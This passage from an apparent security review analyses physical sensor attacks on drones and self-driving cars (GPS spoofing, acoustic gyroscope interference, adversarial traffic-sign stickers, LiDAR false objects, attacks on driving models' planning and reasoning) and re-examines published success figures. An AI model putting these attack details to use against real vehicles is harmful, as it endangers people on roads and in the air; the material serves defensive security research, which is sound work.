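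Published studies rarely give enough data for this calculation. The cost breakdown for the roadside LiDAR system gives neither its total weight nor its power draw. Zeng and colleagues give the capacity of their spoofer's battery, about 37 watt-hours at a typical cell voltage, but not the mass of the device. If the spoofer drew 10 watts, that battery could run it for more than three hours, so energy use is unlikely to be the obstacle. The spoofer's small size suggests a drone could lift it, although flight time and radio range would still need testing.

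Attacks that need high power are harder to launch from a small drone. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* that high-power amplifiers and antenna arrays need more carrying capacity and power than small drones have. They are discussing defences against jamming, but a drone carrying an attacker's transmitter would face the same limits. It may therefore have to fly close to its target to make up for weaker equipment.

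A laser would also need a stabilised mount. At 50 metres, the largest aiming error in the earlier example was 0.34 degrees, and a hovering drone can easily tilt by more than that in a breeze. The mount adds weight, and none of these studies shows how much.

An attacker might use hardware already on the target instead of carrying any. *Rocking Drones* notes that some police and rescue drones may have loudspeakers, which an attacker could take over to disturb the drone's own gyroscope. Xiao and colleagues call this a "self-attack" and propose it for fast drones that an outside signal can hardly reach. For motion sensors, the attack is still only a research idea. The equipment would cost nothing, but the attacker would need access to the drone's software, which most threat models for sensor attacks rule out.

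## Checking how many real vehicles meet an attack's conditions

An attacker with the right equipment can still fail because of the target's hardware or settings. Sound that brings down a drone with one gyroscope may have little effect on a drone with three. A threat model that covers vehicles in general should list each attack's prerequisites, the conditions it cannot succeed without, and estimate how many real vehicles meet all of them.

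A tester finds an attack's conditions by repeating it with one feature of the target changed at a time and noting which changes make it fail. The tester then counts the real vehicles that meet every condition. Multiplying the shares of vehicles that meet each condition can give the wrong answer because conditions often occur together. Suppose that in a fleet of 100 drones, 60 run old software and 40 have a receiver that uses only GPS. Multiplying the shares gives 24 drones that meet both conditions, but the true number could be anything from 0 to 40.

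### Twelve attacks and seven kinds of prerequisite

*A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) examines six types of attack on drones, rovers and underwater robots, each at two levels: demonstrated and worst-case. Researchers have physically carried out the demonstrated attacks. A worst-case attack overcomes every practical limit and corrupts all the sensors of one kind at once, which nobody has confirmed in a physical experiment. For example, sound has disturbed one of a drone's IMUs in experiments, while the worst-case version would disturb all of them.

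The researchers carried out most of the demonstrated attacks on real hardware and recorded the false sensor readings. They then fed these readings to simulated vehicles using a tool they call RVProber. The tool adjusted each attack until it reached its goal, then changed the vehicle and its surroundings to find when the attack stopped working. RVProber ran each test with and without the attack and counted a success only if the vehicle failed with the attack but not without it, so that a crash caused by strong wind, for example, would not count as a successful attack.

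RVProber could not test every combination of software version, setting and environmental condition. ArduPilot alone has 15,840 versions, 1,140 settings and 168 conditions, and choosing just one of each gives 3 billion combinations. RVProber therefore skipped settings unrelated to the attack. It also searched for vulnerable software by repeatedly halving the range of versions, which could miss a weakness that developers fixed and later reintroduced. Because it changed only one setting or environmental condition at a time, it could also miss crashes that require a combination, such as a strong gust and a badly calibrated sensor.

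The table lists the seven kinds of prerequisite, with an example of each from the study.

| Prerequisite | Example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle type | Sound crashed a drone but did not affect a rover, which does not use roll and pitch to drive |
| Sensor configuration | A drone with three gyroscopes recovered when the attack disturbed only one or two |
| Control software | In one comparison, false gyroscope readings crashed a drone running PX4, while ArduPilot filtered them out |
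| Software version | Magnetic interference crashed ArduPilot 3.2.1, made version 3.6.0 lose height and had no visible effect on version 4.3.5 |
| Flight mode | Corrupted sensor data affected a drone that was holding its position automatically, but hardly affected one under manual control |
| Settings | Giving the magnetometer less weight removed the effect of magnetic interference |
| Environment | GPS spoofing that fails in open country can work near buildings that block the real satellites |

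### A GPS attack that failed at first

Kim and colleagues initially failed to reproduce six of the twelve attacks. After they met the prerequisites and adjusted the attacks, eleven worked, some only in simulation. Magnetic interference with a single magnetometer failed because the autopilots give magnetometers little weight.

One of the early failures was a GPS spoofing attack on a PX4 flight controller. The researchers placed the spoofer less than 1 metre from the receiver, in open country, and kept both still. The controller's position estimate did not move, because the receiver used other satellite systems besides GPS and the IMUs still measured the vehicle's motion correctly. The attack worked after the researchers installed a GPS-only receiver and changed the settings so that the software relied more on GPS and less on the IMUs.

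In the experiment, these two conditions were enough for the attack, but the researchers had to weaken the target to create them. They report that 18,271 of 30,059 logs from real users (60.8%) met both conditions. This is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, in which no log met all the conditions for the demonstrated GPS attack to cause a crash. Only 5.94% of the ArduPilot logs came from vehicles of the right type with the right sensors.

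The different goals may explain part of the gap, because shifting a position estimate is easier than causing a crash. But 60.8% is very close to the 60.98% of PX4 logs that met the conditions for worst-case spoofing, which forges the signals of every satellite system. The 60.8% figure is therefore weak evidence that most drones have a GPS-only receiver, especially since most modern receivers use several systems.

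An attacker may also be able to create a missing condition or wait for it. Kim and colleagues note that an attacker could jam the real satellite signals before sending false GPS signals, although they did not test this. An attacker could wait until the drone flies among tall buildings, but cannot choose which software version it runs. A threat model should list the conditions the attacker can control.

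The attacks required 4.4 kinds of condition on average, many of which the original papers had not reported. The study's detailed results give lower averages, 4.2 for ArduPilot and 2.8 for PX4, so it is unclear where 4.4 comes from. The number of conditions is a poor measure of an attack's difficulty, because one rare condition can rule out nearly every vehicle. Projecting false images for an optical-flow sensor requires few conditions, but only about 10% of the vehicles use such a sensor.

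### Results for each attack

Kim and colleagues measured how common the prerequisites were in 29,958 logs from PX4's public database and 101 that they collected by hand from ArduPilot's user forum. The table gives the percentage of logs that met every condition for a crash.

| Attack (demonstrated / worst case) | ArduPilot, demonstrated | ArduPilot, worst case | PX4, demonstrated | PX4, worst case |
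|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS spoofing (GPS only / all satellite systems) | 0 | 58.4 | 0 | 61.0 |
| GNSS jamming (intermittent / complete) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound (one IMU / all IMUs) | 0 | 64.4 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Magnetic interference (one magnetometer / all) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interference with internal data lines (partial / full corruption) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| False images for optical flow (part of the view / all of it) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
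| Average | 10.7 | 31.2 | 20.4 | 30.6 |

Worst-case attacks account for about three-quarters of ArduPilot's overall average and 60% of PX4's. Including them raises the share most for GNSS spoofing, from 0 to about 60% on both autopilots.

The demonstrated averages depend heavily on one attack, which interferes with the data lines that connect the sensors to the flight controller. Other researchers had demonstrated this attack physically, but Kim and colleagues lacked the equipment, so they estimated the sensor errors from a video and simulated the rest. Without this attack, the demonstrated average falls to zero for ArduPilot and about 12% for PX4.

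The table also shows how much a single condition can change the result. About 90% of the ArduPilot logs had a vehicle type and sensors that GNSS jamming could affect. But a crash also required version 3.5.0 or older, among other conditions, and no log met all of them.

### Where the 57% comes from

The study's best-known result is that an average of 57.08% of real users are vulnerable. That figure is far above every average in the table, and Kim and colleagues do not show how they calculated it. It most likely combines two kinds of attacker and three goals.

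Their black-box attacker knows nothing about the vehicle's hardware, software or surroundings and uses an attack blindly. Their white-box attacker knows all three and picks whichever of the twelve attacks will work, including the worst-case ones. The next table gives the percentage of logs vulnerable to each attacker, with the black-box figures averaged over the twelve attacks.

| Attacker and autopilot | Crash | Instability | Mission failure |
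|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, ArduPilot | 21.0 | 21.0 | 30.4 |
| Black-box, PX4 | 25.5 | 37.1 | 47.2 |
| White-box, ArduPilot | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| White-box, PX4 | 77.1 | 100 | 100 |

The mean of these twelve numbers is 57.1%, which rounds to the published average of 57%. If the researchers calculated it this way, their average combines the chance that one particular attack works with the chance that at least one of twelve does. The mean is about 30% for the black-box attacker and 84% for the white-box attacker.

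A threat model should use the figure that fits its attacker. If the attacker has one kind of equipment and wants to crash an unknown drone, that figure is the average, 23%, or 16% if only demonstrated attacks count. An attacker who can study the target and use any of the twelve attacks would do much better, but would need much more equipment, some of which may not exist.

### What the logs can and cannot show

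The 57% appears to give both autopilots equal weight, so one ArduPilot log counts as much as about 297 PX4 logs. ArduPilot runs on more than a million vehicles, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025). Even if the 101 ArduPilot logs were a random sample, a result of 0% would be consistent with a true share of up to about 3%, and a result of 64% with a true share of 55% to 74%.

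The logs are not a random sample, because users chose to upload them. People often post a log when they want help with a problem, so test flights and faulty vehicles may be overrepresented. One user can also upload many logs, so "57% of users" is an imprecise description of the result.

Some conditions also change from flight to flight. Kim and colleagues found that 24.7% of ArduPilot users were safe even from the white-box attacker because they were flying manually. Those users would lose that protection if they switched to an automatic mode. Software changes too, and the newest logs date from February 2023.

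The study covers only two open-source autopilots and no cars. It leaves out drones from DJI, a large manufacturer, partly because their control software is not public. Researchers studying cars often don't test attacks against sensor fusion, which is an important condition. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been evaluated this way.

Kim and colleagues also left out the cost and availability of the attacker's equipment, because these change over time. In their physical tests, the speaker was about 15 centimetres from the flight controller, and they had removed the controller's shielding. The electromagnet's range was under 30 centimetres. A "vulnerable" vehicle in this study is therefore one that would fail if the false signal reached its sensor, whether or not an attacker could deliver that signal from a realistic distance.

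The simulations seem fairly reliable for the attacks the researchers could check. They carried out 33 physical attacks under randomly chosen sets of conditions, and the results agreed with the simulations. Eleven of these attacks spoofed GPS, but only 2 targeted optical flow, and none jammed GNSS or disturbed the data lines.

If all 500 drones in a manufacturer's fleet have the same hardware, software and settings, an attack that depends on those three things will work on all of them or none. The manufacturer can therefore test one drone against the list of prerequisites, without surveying other people's drones, and then check how often the fleet flies in the modes and places where the attack works.

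### The developers' objection

Kim and colleagues reported ten of the attacks to the developers of ArduPilot, PX4 and a third autopilot, Paparazzi. Some developers replied that newer flight controllers and well-tuned filters would stop the attacks. Others said hardware designers should deal with the attacks, because they begin at the sensor.

The researchers call both beliefs misconceptions. They traced several crashes to the autopilots' own fail-safe software, which is meant to protect the vehicle when a sensor fails. When they simulated sound disturbing all the IMUs, ArduPilot misclassified the false readings as vibration and switched to a less accurate way of estimating its motion. With that fail-safe turned off, the drone stayed stable for 50 seconds longer, but then ArduPilot stopped using GPS because its readings conflicted with those of the corrupted IMUs. PX4 reacted too late and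 only sent the user a warning.

In simulation, the drones stayed reasonably stable after the researchers changed the fail-safes to hand control to the pilot. This is good evidence against the second belief, since a software change helped even though the attack began at the sensor. The change would help less on a drone with no pilot ready to take over.

The first belief is partly right. Five of the six demonstrated attacks could not crash any of the ArduPilot configurations in the logs, and newer versions resisted attacks that had brought down older ones. PX4 also has more protection against GPS attacks than the study suggests. Kim and colleagues say the developers of all three autopilots deploy no countermeasures intended to prevent sensor attacks. But a reply in *RS4 / PC4-Paranoid*, a discussion on the PX4 forum, points out that PX4's estimator already uses spoofing and jamming warnings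 from the GPS driver and rejects implausible positions and speeds.

### Later attacks on single drones

In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim (2026) found that PX4 and ArduPilot both correct gyroscope errors only after comparing the drone's movement with GPS, by which time a false reading has already affected the motors. In simulation, PX4 took about 2.5 seconds to start correcting a false gyroscope reading, compared with 0.14 seconds for an accelerometer.

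They trained a neural network to exploit this delay. It steered simulated PX4 drones into a target area with a radius of 10 metres in 85% of trials. According to Han and Kim's conference slides, the same network also worked on nine types of ArduPilot aircraft without retraining, with success rates from 54% to 88%. This attack depends much less on the choice of autopilot than the sound attacks in the 2024 study did.

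The network also succeeded in all seven flights with real drones, but the researchers emulated the false gyroscope readings instead of attacking the sensor. They assume an attacker who can control the gyroscope error precisely and track the drone from outside, and they describe the result as an upper bound. The flights confirm that the autopilots are vulnerable to false readings, but not that an attacker could produce them in flight.

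Han and Kim also say that modern sensor fusion and fail-safes trivially detect GPS spoofing. This claim is too broad because it ignores slow, stealthy drifts like the one Khazraei and colleagues simulated.

Another attack has prerequisites that the 2024 study did not count. Erba, Castellanos and colleagues showed in *CONFUSENSE* (2025) that a single message on a drone's internal wiring can make a sensor slow down or stop updating, and that the effect lasts after the attacker is out of range. They tested this on five hardware platforms and two autopilots. All the commercial sensors they reviewed accept settings over such wiring, which has no authentication, so the vulnerable hardware is probably common. But the attacker also needs a copy of the target's hardware to study and a way to reach the wiring, such as a tampered component or electromagnetic interference, and a count of vulnerable drones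 would not measure how often an attacker has that access.

### Drone swarms

Drones that fly as a group share their positions, so a false position on one can affect the others. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) simulated attacks that shifted one drone's GPS position by 5 or 10 metres. Many detectors ignore errors this small because GPS can be that far off without an attack. But when the spoofed drone moved away, its neighbours tried to keep formation, and some hit an obstacle or each other.

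The researchers tested two published swarm-control algorithms, Vicsek and Olfati-Saber. They simulated 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and GPS error, and searched each mission for a way to cause a collision or similar failure. The table gives the percentage of missions in which they found one.

| Swarm size | Vicsek, 5 m error | Vicsek, 10 m error | Olfati-Saber, 5 m error | Olfati-Saber, 10 m error |
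|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones | 28 | 49 | 61 | 75 |
| 10 drones | 42 | 65 | 87 | 99 |
| 15 drones | 83 | 94 | 97 | 100 |

Larger swarms were more vulnerable, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the drones flying closer together. The attacks were also short, averaging 8 seconds of spoofing for the Vicsek control algorithm and 1.15 seconds for Olfati-Saber. Swarm size and control algorithm therefore belong on the list of prerequisites, although they were not relevant to the 2024 study.

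These percentages do not give an attacker's chance of success in one attempt, because the search could try many combinations of target drone, direction and duration on a simulated copy of the mission. Yao and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the swarm's route, its control algorithm and the obstacle's position. The simulations had no wind or other environmental noise, and the obstacle was always in the same place.

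The attacker must also spoof one drone without affecting its neighbours. Yao and colleagues argue that careful control of the signal makes this possible if the drones are at least 2 metres apart, but they did not test it physically. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different attack that uses several synchronised transmitters to spoof receivers over a wide area. A threat model for a swarm should therefore specify whether the attacker can spoof one drone or all of them, and whether the drones' receivers would accept the false signals. If the receivers reject GPS-only spoofing, as the multi-system receiver did in Kim and colleagues' first test, an attacker who can forge only GPS signals could not disturb the formation this way.

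## Following a sensor error through to the vehicle's behaviour

A false reading may not change how a vehicle moves, even if the vehicle meets every condition for an attack. The tracker may drop a false detection, another sensor may contradict it, or the planner may receive it too late to act. Researchers therefore distinguish component-level success (causing an error in one sensor or model) from system-level success (changing the vehicle's behaviour).

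*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three attacks that hide objects from cameras. It combined four object detectors with tracking, planning, control and a specific traffic situation, and measured outcomes such as collisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) summarises such work as showing that an attack can make a detector fail more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on the vehicle.

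### Traffic-sign attacks on four commercial cars

Most research on fooling traffic-sign recognition uses recognition models that anyone can download. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from best-selling US brands. The cars' software is closed, with no general way to reverse-engineer it, so the researchers used transfer attacks designed on public recognition models. They considered this the most realistic approach for an attacker, and earlier papers had used it to claim effects on commercial cars.

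The tests covered hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign stop the car from recognising it. Three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, had already worked in physical tests on models other than the one they were designed on. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three. On the original models, the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the published ones or better.

Each of the three attacks came in two versions, designed on different public models. One of the four cars recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so the six versions were tested on five sign functions, giving 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour (8 kilometres per hour) on the roof of a car park, in bright afternoon light. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react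 to it.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. None of the six versions worked on that car's speed-limit function. The published transfer rates predicted these results poorly, since the attack with the highest rate did not work on any car.

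An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three runs in a row about once in 20, so a single result of zero from three runs is weak evidence. But 28 such results make it very unlikely that these attacks work on commercial cars in general. Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% arises because earlier papers generally counted individual camera frames, while this study counted whole approaches to a sign.

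Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested only four, and they do not reveal which four. By their sales figures, the four tested brands account for roughly 19% to 30%, depending on which brand was not tested. One model also may not represent everything a brand sells.

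### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why so few attacks worked, the researchers parked each car and showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds. They hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the hidden sign every time. Tracking software typically drops an object less than 3 seconds after it stops detecting it, but those three cars stored the sign and its location until they had passed it.

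This memory makes it easier to fake a sign, because the car stores a sign after a single detection. It also makes it harder to hide a real sign, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it.

Suppose an approach contains n independent moments at which the car could detect and store a sign, and the attack works at each moment with probability p. A hiding attack works at the first two moments with probability p × p, and at all n with probability

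P(hiding) = pⁿ.

An invented sign fails only if the car misses it at all n moments, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It therefore succeeds with probability

P(inventing) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an approach has ten independent detection moments, an attack that must hide a sign at all of them succeeds on only 35% of approaches, even if it works 90% of the time at each moment. An attack that needs to cause a false sign detection only once succeeds on 65% of approaches, even if it works only 10% of the time at each moment.

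Real attacks work better at some distances than others, so Wang, Xie and colleagues multiply separate rates for each stretch of road. They calculate the number of moments as d / (vt), where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the shortest time it needs to store a detection. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) and a detection distance of 30 metres, there are about 2 moments if t is 1 second, and a hiding attack with p = 0.9 would succeed 79% of the time. If t is 0.05 seconds, there are about 45 moments, and the same attack would succeed less than 1% of the time. The parked-car tests show only that t is at most about 1 second, so the researchers average over values from 0.05 to 1 second.

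The table gives their estimates for printed attacks on stop signs, measured outdoors on public models.

| Hiding attack | Knowledge of the detection model | Average success per frame | Estimated success per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | White-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | White-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three | Transfer to six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

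The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between attacks. One version of SIB makes the system detect a stop sign that isn't there. With white-box access, it worked in about a third as many frames as the version that hides a sign, but its estimated success per vehicle approach was 87.6%, nearly twice as high. A change to an attack of this kind raised its success per frame from under 70% to over 80%, but its estimated success per approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

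Hiding attacks are easier to defend against than invented signs. A defence defeats a hiding attack on a car with this memory by restoring detection once during the approach, but it has to reject invented signs every time.

The 6.67% result for the hiding attacks may understate how well the same stickers would work on a road, because the test speed was low. Under the researchers' formula, a car at 5 miles per hour has six times as many chances to detect a sign as one at 30. With t = 1 second and p = 0.9, hiding would succeed on 24% of approaches at 5 miles per hour and 79% at 30.

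Memory also cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attack versions and the car that the attacks fooled had it. The cars' detection models may differ too much from the public ones.

### When the moments are not independent

Successive camera frames show the same sticker in the same light from nearly the same angle, so their results are rarely independent. The two formulas can therefore be badly wrong.

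Suppose an attack meant to hide a sign from a car fails on one day in ten because of poor light, and works throughout the approach on the other nine. Its average success rate is 90%, whether measured per moment or per approach. If the attack instead fails only in the last tenth of every approach, the average per moment is still 90%, but the car detects the sign on every approach.

If only the average p is known, the true success rate can be anywhere from max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) to p for hiding, and from p to min(1, np) for inventing. With ten moments, the 35% for hiding could be anything from 0 to 90%, and the 65% for inventing anything from 10% to 100%.

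The tests on commercial cars suggest strong dependence. All 30 combinations gave the same result in all three runs, and some would probably have given mixed results if the chances were independent. A tester who can run whole approaches should count their outcomes directly, on several days and in different light.

### From the dashboard to the brakes

The study of four cars recorded what each car displayed but not how it drove. A driver may see a stop sign that the car misses and stop anyway, and a false sign on the display may not make the car brake.

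*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested both steps for invented signs, using printed images that a model recognises as a traffic sign but most people do not. Two commercial systems displayed a false speed limit or children-crossing sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. This fits the prediction that inventing a sign is easier than hiding one, although the tests covered only these two systems on a sunny afternoon.

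The researchers then simulated a full driving system approaching a false stop sign. Their new attack made the vehicle stop in all ten runs, while three older attacks never did. The older images were recognisable only at short range, which left too little time to affect the vehicle's decision. In an outdoor test of detection alone, the new attack worked from 30 metres, while SIB worked only from about 15 metres, a distance a vehicle covers in 1.1 seconds at 30 miles per hour.

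The formula for making the vehicle detect a sign that isn't there should therefore count only the moments when the vehicle still has time to react. If only the first four of ten moments leave enough time, an attack with p = 0.1 at each moment makes the vehicle stop on 34% of approaches, rather than the 65% obtained by counting all ten.

### Forcing the model's output

An attack may fail because it was too weak or because later software blocked it. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, found a way to distinguish these explanations by testing three open-source driving programs, NEAT, TCP and Rails, in the CARLA driving simulator. Their attacker had white-box knowledge of the neural network that processes camera images but no access to the other software, and could only place a printed patch in the scene.

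Patches designed to stop the vehicle worked on all three programs, but those designed to steer it off course failed at first, even when they changed the direction the network chose. NEAT and TCP have a rule that steers towards the next GPS point on the route if the network's path strays too far from it.

The researchers then bypassed the patch and set the network's output to a constant left turn, but the vehicles still stayed in their lane. When the researchers switched off the GPS rule, the forced turn took both vehicles out of the lane. With the rule off, a patch also worked on TCP but not on NEAT, probably because of the controller that converts NEAT's planned path into steering.

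Forcing the worst possible output and checking whether the vehicle stays safe lets a tester separate the strength of the safeguard from the quality of the attack. If the vehicle stays safe, a better adversarial patch will not help the attacker. If it becomes unsafe, the failure of one patch is weak evidence that the vehicle is protected.

The protection in these tests also depended on GPS, which Wong and colleagues' attacker could not alter. An attacker who could spoof GPS might use the same rule to steer the vehicle. The researchers calculated that the rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town, so other locations may still be vulnerable. They tested the patches at only two locations and turned off realistic lighting on the patches, which makes the simulation weaker evidence about real roads.

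### Tracing an error from sensor to action

For their 2025 review, Zhang and colleagues selected 121 papers and drew a graph for each attack, connecting the physical attack to errors inside the software and then to a consequence such as a collision. Each connection has a condition, such as the LiDAR outweighing the camera in sensor fusion. Each error has ratings for properties such as how precisely the attacker controls it, how long it lasts and how close to the vehicle it appears. Two experts drew each graph independently and resolved their differences afterwards.

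In their LiDAR example, an attacker can cause hard braking in two ways. The first is to create a false car directly in front of the vehicle, which is difficult on newer sensors. The second is to create a moving false car farther away. The tracker estimates its speed, the prediction software extrapolates its path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. For example, suppose a false car appears 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, and seems to move sideways towards the vehicle's path at 2 metres per second. It would enter that path after 2 seconds, just as a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second reached the same point.

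The second path doesn't require the attacker to fake a close object, but the attacker has to move the false car consistently over many scans. Tracking and prediction can therefore amplify an error as well as filter it out.

Besides the lack of tests against sensor fusion, the review finds several constraints that attack papers often leave out:

- **Precision.** One attack calculates false GPS positions from the victim's own LiDAR data, which an outside attacker is unlikely to have.
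- **Continuity.** In one study of prediction software, keeping up an error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.
- **Distance.** An object that could hide from a LiDAR at 5 metres became less effective as the vehicle got closer.
- **Scenario.** A misread sign or a late detection causes a crash only in particular traffic situations.
- **Real software.** Apollo uses the neural network that researchers have attacked for prediction only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

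The last constraint can prevent an attack from working. In one study, small changes to the LiDAR data for a parked car caused prediction software to forecast that the car would move. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would not predict a path for a stationary object, so this error would have no effect on that system.

The review also proposes new attacks and tests three of them on recorded driving data. In one test, the researchers switched a car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, which left the prediction software with too little data to predict the car's path. The researchers altered the software's data directly, so the result shows that the error can spread but not that an attacker could cause it.

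Fifteen specialists each checked a graph for a paper they had written or knew well. On each measure of correctness, at least 90% rated their graph correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how it handled uncertainty. The graphs contain no probabilities, so they are better for finding the conditions an attack depends on than for estimating how often the attack would succeed.

### Control loops

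In their survey of sensor hardware, Xiao and colleagues examine how control loops, sensor fusion and learned perception can limit the effect of a false reading. They conclude that none of the three is a complete defence.

A control loop repeatedly measures the vehicle's state, compares it with the intended state and corrects the difference. This can dampen errors that change direction quickly. Xiao and colleagues report that flight controllers are immune to most false gyroscope signals that oscillate faster than about 5 times a second.

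An autopilot adds up rotation rates over time to estimate the vehicle's angle, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. A false rate that swings between plus and minus 10 degrees per second, five times a second, changes the estimated angle by only about 0.6 degrees. A steady false rate causes an angle error that keeps growing until another sensor corrects it.

Control loops also make readings easier to check, because the software can predict how the vehicle should respond to each command. A large difference between the prediction and the reading can trigger an alarm or a fail-safe. But the crashes in Kim and colleagues' simulations showed that the fail-safe itself can make things worse.

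A controller that keeps a vehicle steady can turn a false sensor reading into real motion. If a sensor reports a tilt that does not exist, the controller works as designed and drives the motors to correct it, which tilts the vehicle. Xiao and colleagues cite attacks in which false motion data made a stabiliser shake the device it was supposed to steady.

### Sensor fusion

Fusion checks sensors against each other, so an attacker may have to deceive several at once. This is difficult even with sensors of the same kind. For example, different IMU models usually resonate at different frequencies.

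Fusion gives more weight to sensors it considers reliable, so its protection varies with the surroundings. Suppose a car combines a GPS position with a typical error of 1 metre and a LiDAR position with a typical error of σ metres. If the errors are independent, the best estimate gives GPS a weight of

w = σ² / (σ² + 1²).

The table shows what happens if an attacker shifts the GPS position by 5 metres.

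| | LiDAR position reliable | LiDAR position uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Typical LiDAR error | 0.1 m | 2 m |
| Weight of GPS | 1% | 80% |
| Shift in the combined position if the software accepts the GPS reading | 5 cm | 4 m |
| Disagreement between the sensors, in standard deviations | 5.0 | 2.2 |

Uncertainty in the vehicle's own position estimate helps the attacker because it gives GPS more influence and makes the disagreement between the two look less suspicious. Software that rejects differences above 3 standard deviations would discard the false position when this uncertainty is low and accept it when the uncertainty is high.

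*Drift with Devil* exploited this effect in a system that combined GPS, LiDAR and an IMU. Xiao and colleagues explain that GPS spoofing could take over the position estimate when the LiDAR and IMU were both uncertain. An attacker outside the car cannot directly see when that happens, so they may have to keep spoofing until it does.

A single cause can also affect several sensors. Interference through a shared power supply can reach every redundant sensor connected to it. Zhang and colleagues cite a physical object designed to go undetected by both a camera and a LiDAR. Adding sensors helps only if the attack cannot reach them all in the same way.

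Fusion can make an error worse. In another of their tests on recorded data, Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by 1 second but left the camera images unchanged. The fusion model then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The camera data were accurate, but the model was combining them with LiDAR data from an earlier moment. The effect of a delay depends on the model, and this one is particularly sensitive to late LiDAR data.

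### Learned perception

A neural network can often recognise an object despite noise or missing data, so random interference may not change its output. Such interference is even less likely to cause the specific mistake an attacker wants.

Attackers get around this by searching for signals that the network handles badly, such as the LiDAR patterns that Apollo mistook for a vehicle. Xiao and colleagues describe the search as an optimisation problem in which attackers adjust the physical signal until the model makes the error they want.

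The 60 false points made three different detectors report a car, so some weaknesses are common to several models. In the tests on commercial cars, however, attacks designed for one model often failed on another. Learned perception is therefore a reasonable filter for random errors, but how well it protects against deliberate ones depends on how closely the attacker's model resembles the target's.

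*ReasonBreak* (2026) tested attacks on Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, two models that turn sensor data directly into driving decisions and also produce written reasoning. In closed-loop tests, attacks on the planned path succeeded 72% of the time on Alpamayo1 and 48% on Alpamayo1.5. Attacks intended to change the meaning of the written reasoning succeeded 48% to 62% of the time on Alpamayo1 and 40% to 44% on Alpamayo1.5. The results show that combining perception and planning in one model does not prevent these attacks, although the success rates do not measure crashes.

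### Why the vehicle has to drive during the test

A vehicle's sensor data guides its movements, which change what the sensors measure next. Xu and colleagues identify seven paths from false sensor data to a wrong action, and two of them go through this cycle twice. In one, false IMU data can make a camera stabiliser compensate for motion that never happened. This blurs the image, and the vehicle misidentifies an object in it. In the other, a false position makes a car look for a traffic light in the wrong part of the image and respond to the wrong light.

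A test on recorded data would miss effects like these because the recording does not respond to the vehicle's actions. Such a test can also exaggerate an attack, since a real vehicle might slow down or change its viewing angle and then detect the object correctly. A closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's actions affect its later sensor data, captures both these effects and the vehicle's possible recovery.

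Simulation is the cheapest way to run a closed-loop test. *AD²* (2026) used closed-loop simulation to study how driving models respond to camera blur caused by sound, image distortion caused by electromagnetic interference, and digitally added objects. It notes that an error in one step can affect later inputs and grow. The simulation still has to reproduce the attack accurately, which is why *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware. The LiDAR tests with a small Autoware vehicle were of this kind, but only at low speed.

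Every closed-loop test, like Kim and colleagues' simulations, needs runs without the attack. In *ReasonBreak*, some runs were unsafe even without an attack, and the attacks tended to make those failures happen sooner. If a vehicle leaves its lane in 10 of 50 normal runs and 25 of 50 attacked ones, the attack has raised the failure rate from 20% to 50%.

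## Rating how feasible an attack is

A feasibility rating combines separate estimates of an attack's difficulty into one grade, so a manufacturer can compare attacks and decide which to address first. Others can check the grade only if they can see the estimates behind it. The usual reference in vehicle engineering is ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard published in 2021.

One of the standard's example methods, attack potential, adds up points for five factors. It comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. A higher total means the attack takes more work and is therefore less feasible. The table gives the standard's values as reproduced in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026).

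| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day (0); up to 1 week (1); up to 1 month (4); up to 6 months (17); longer (19) |
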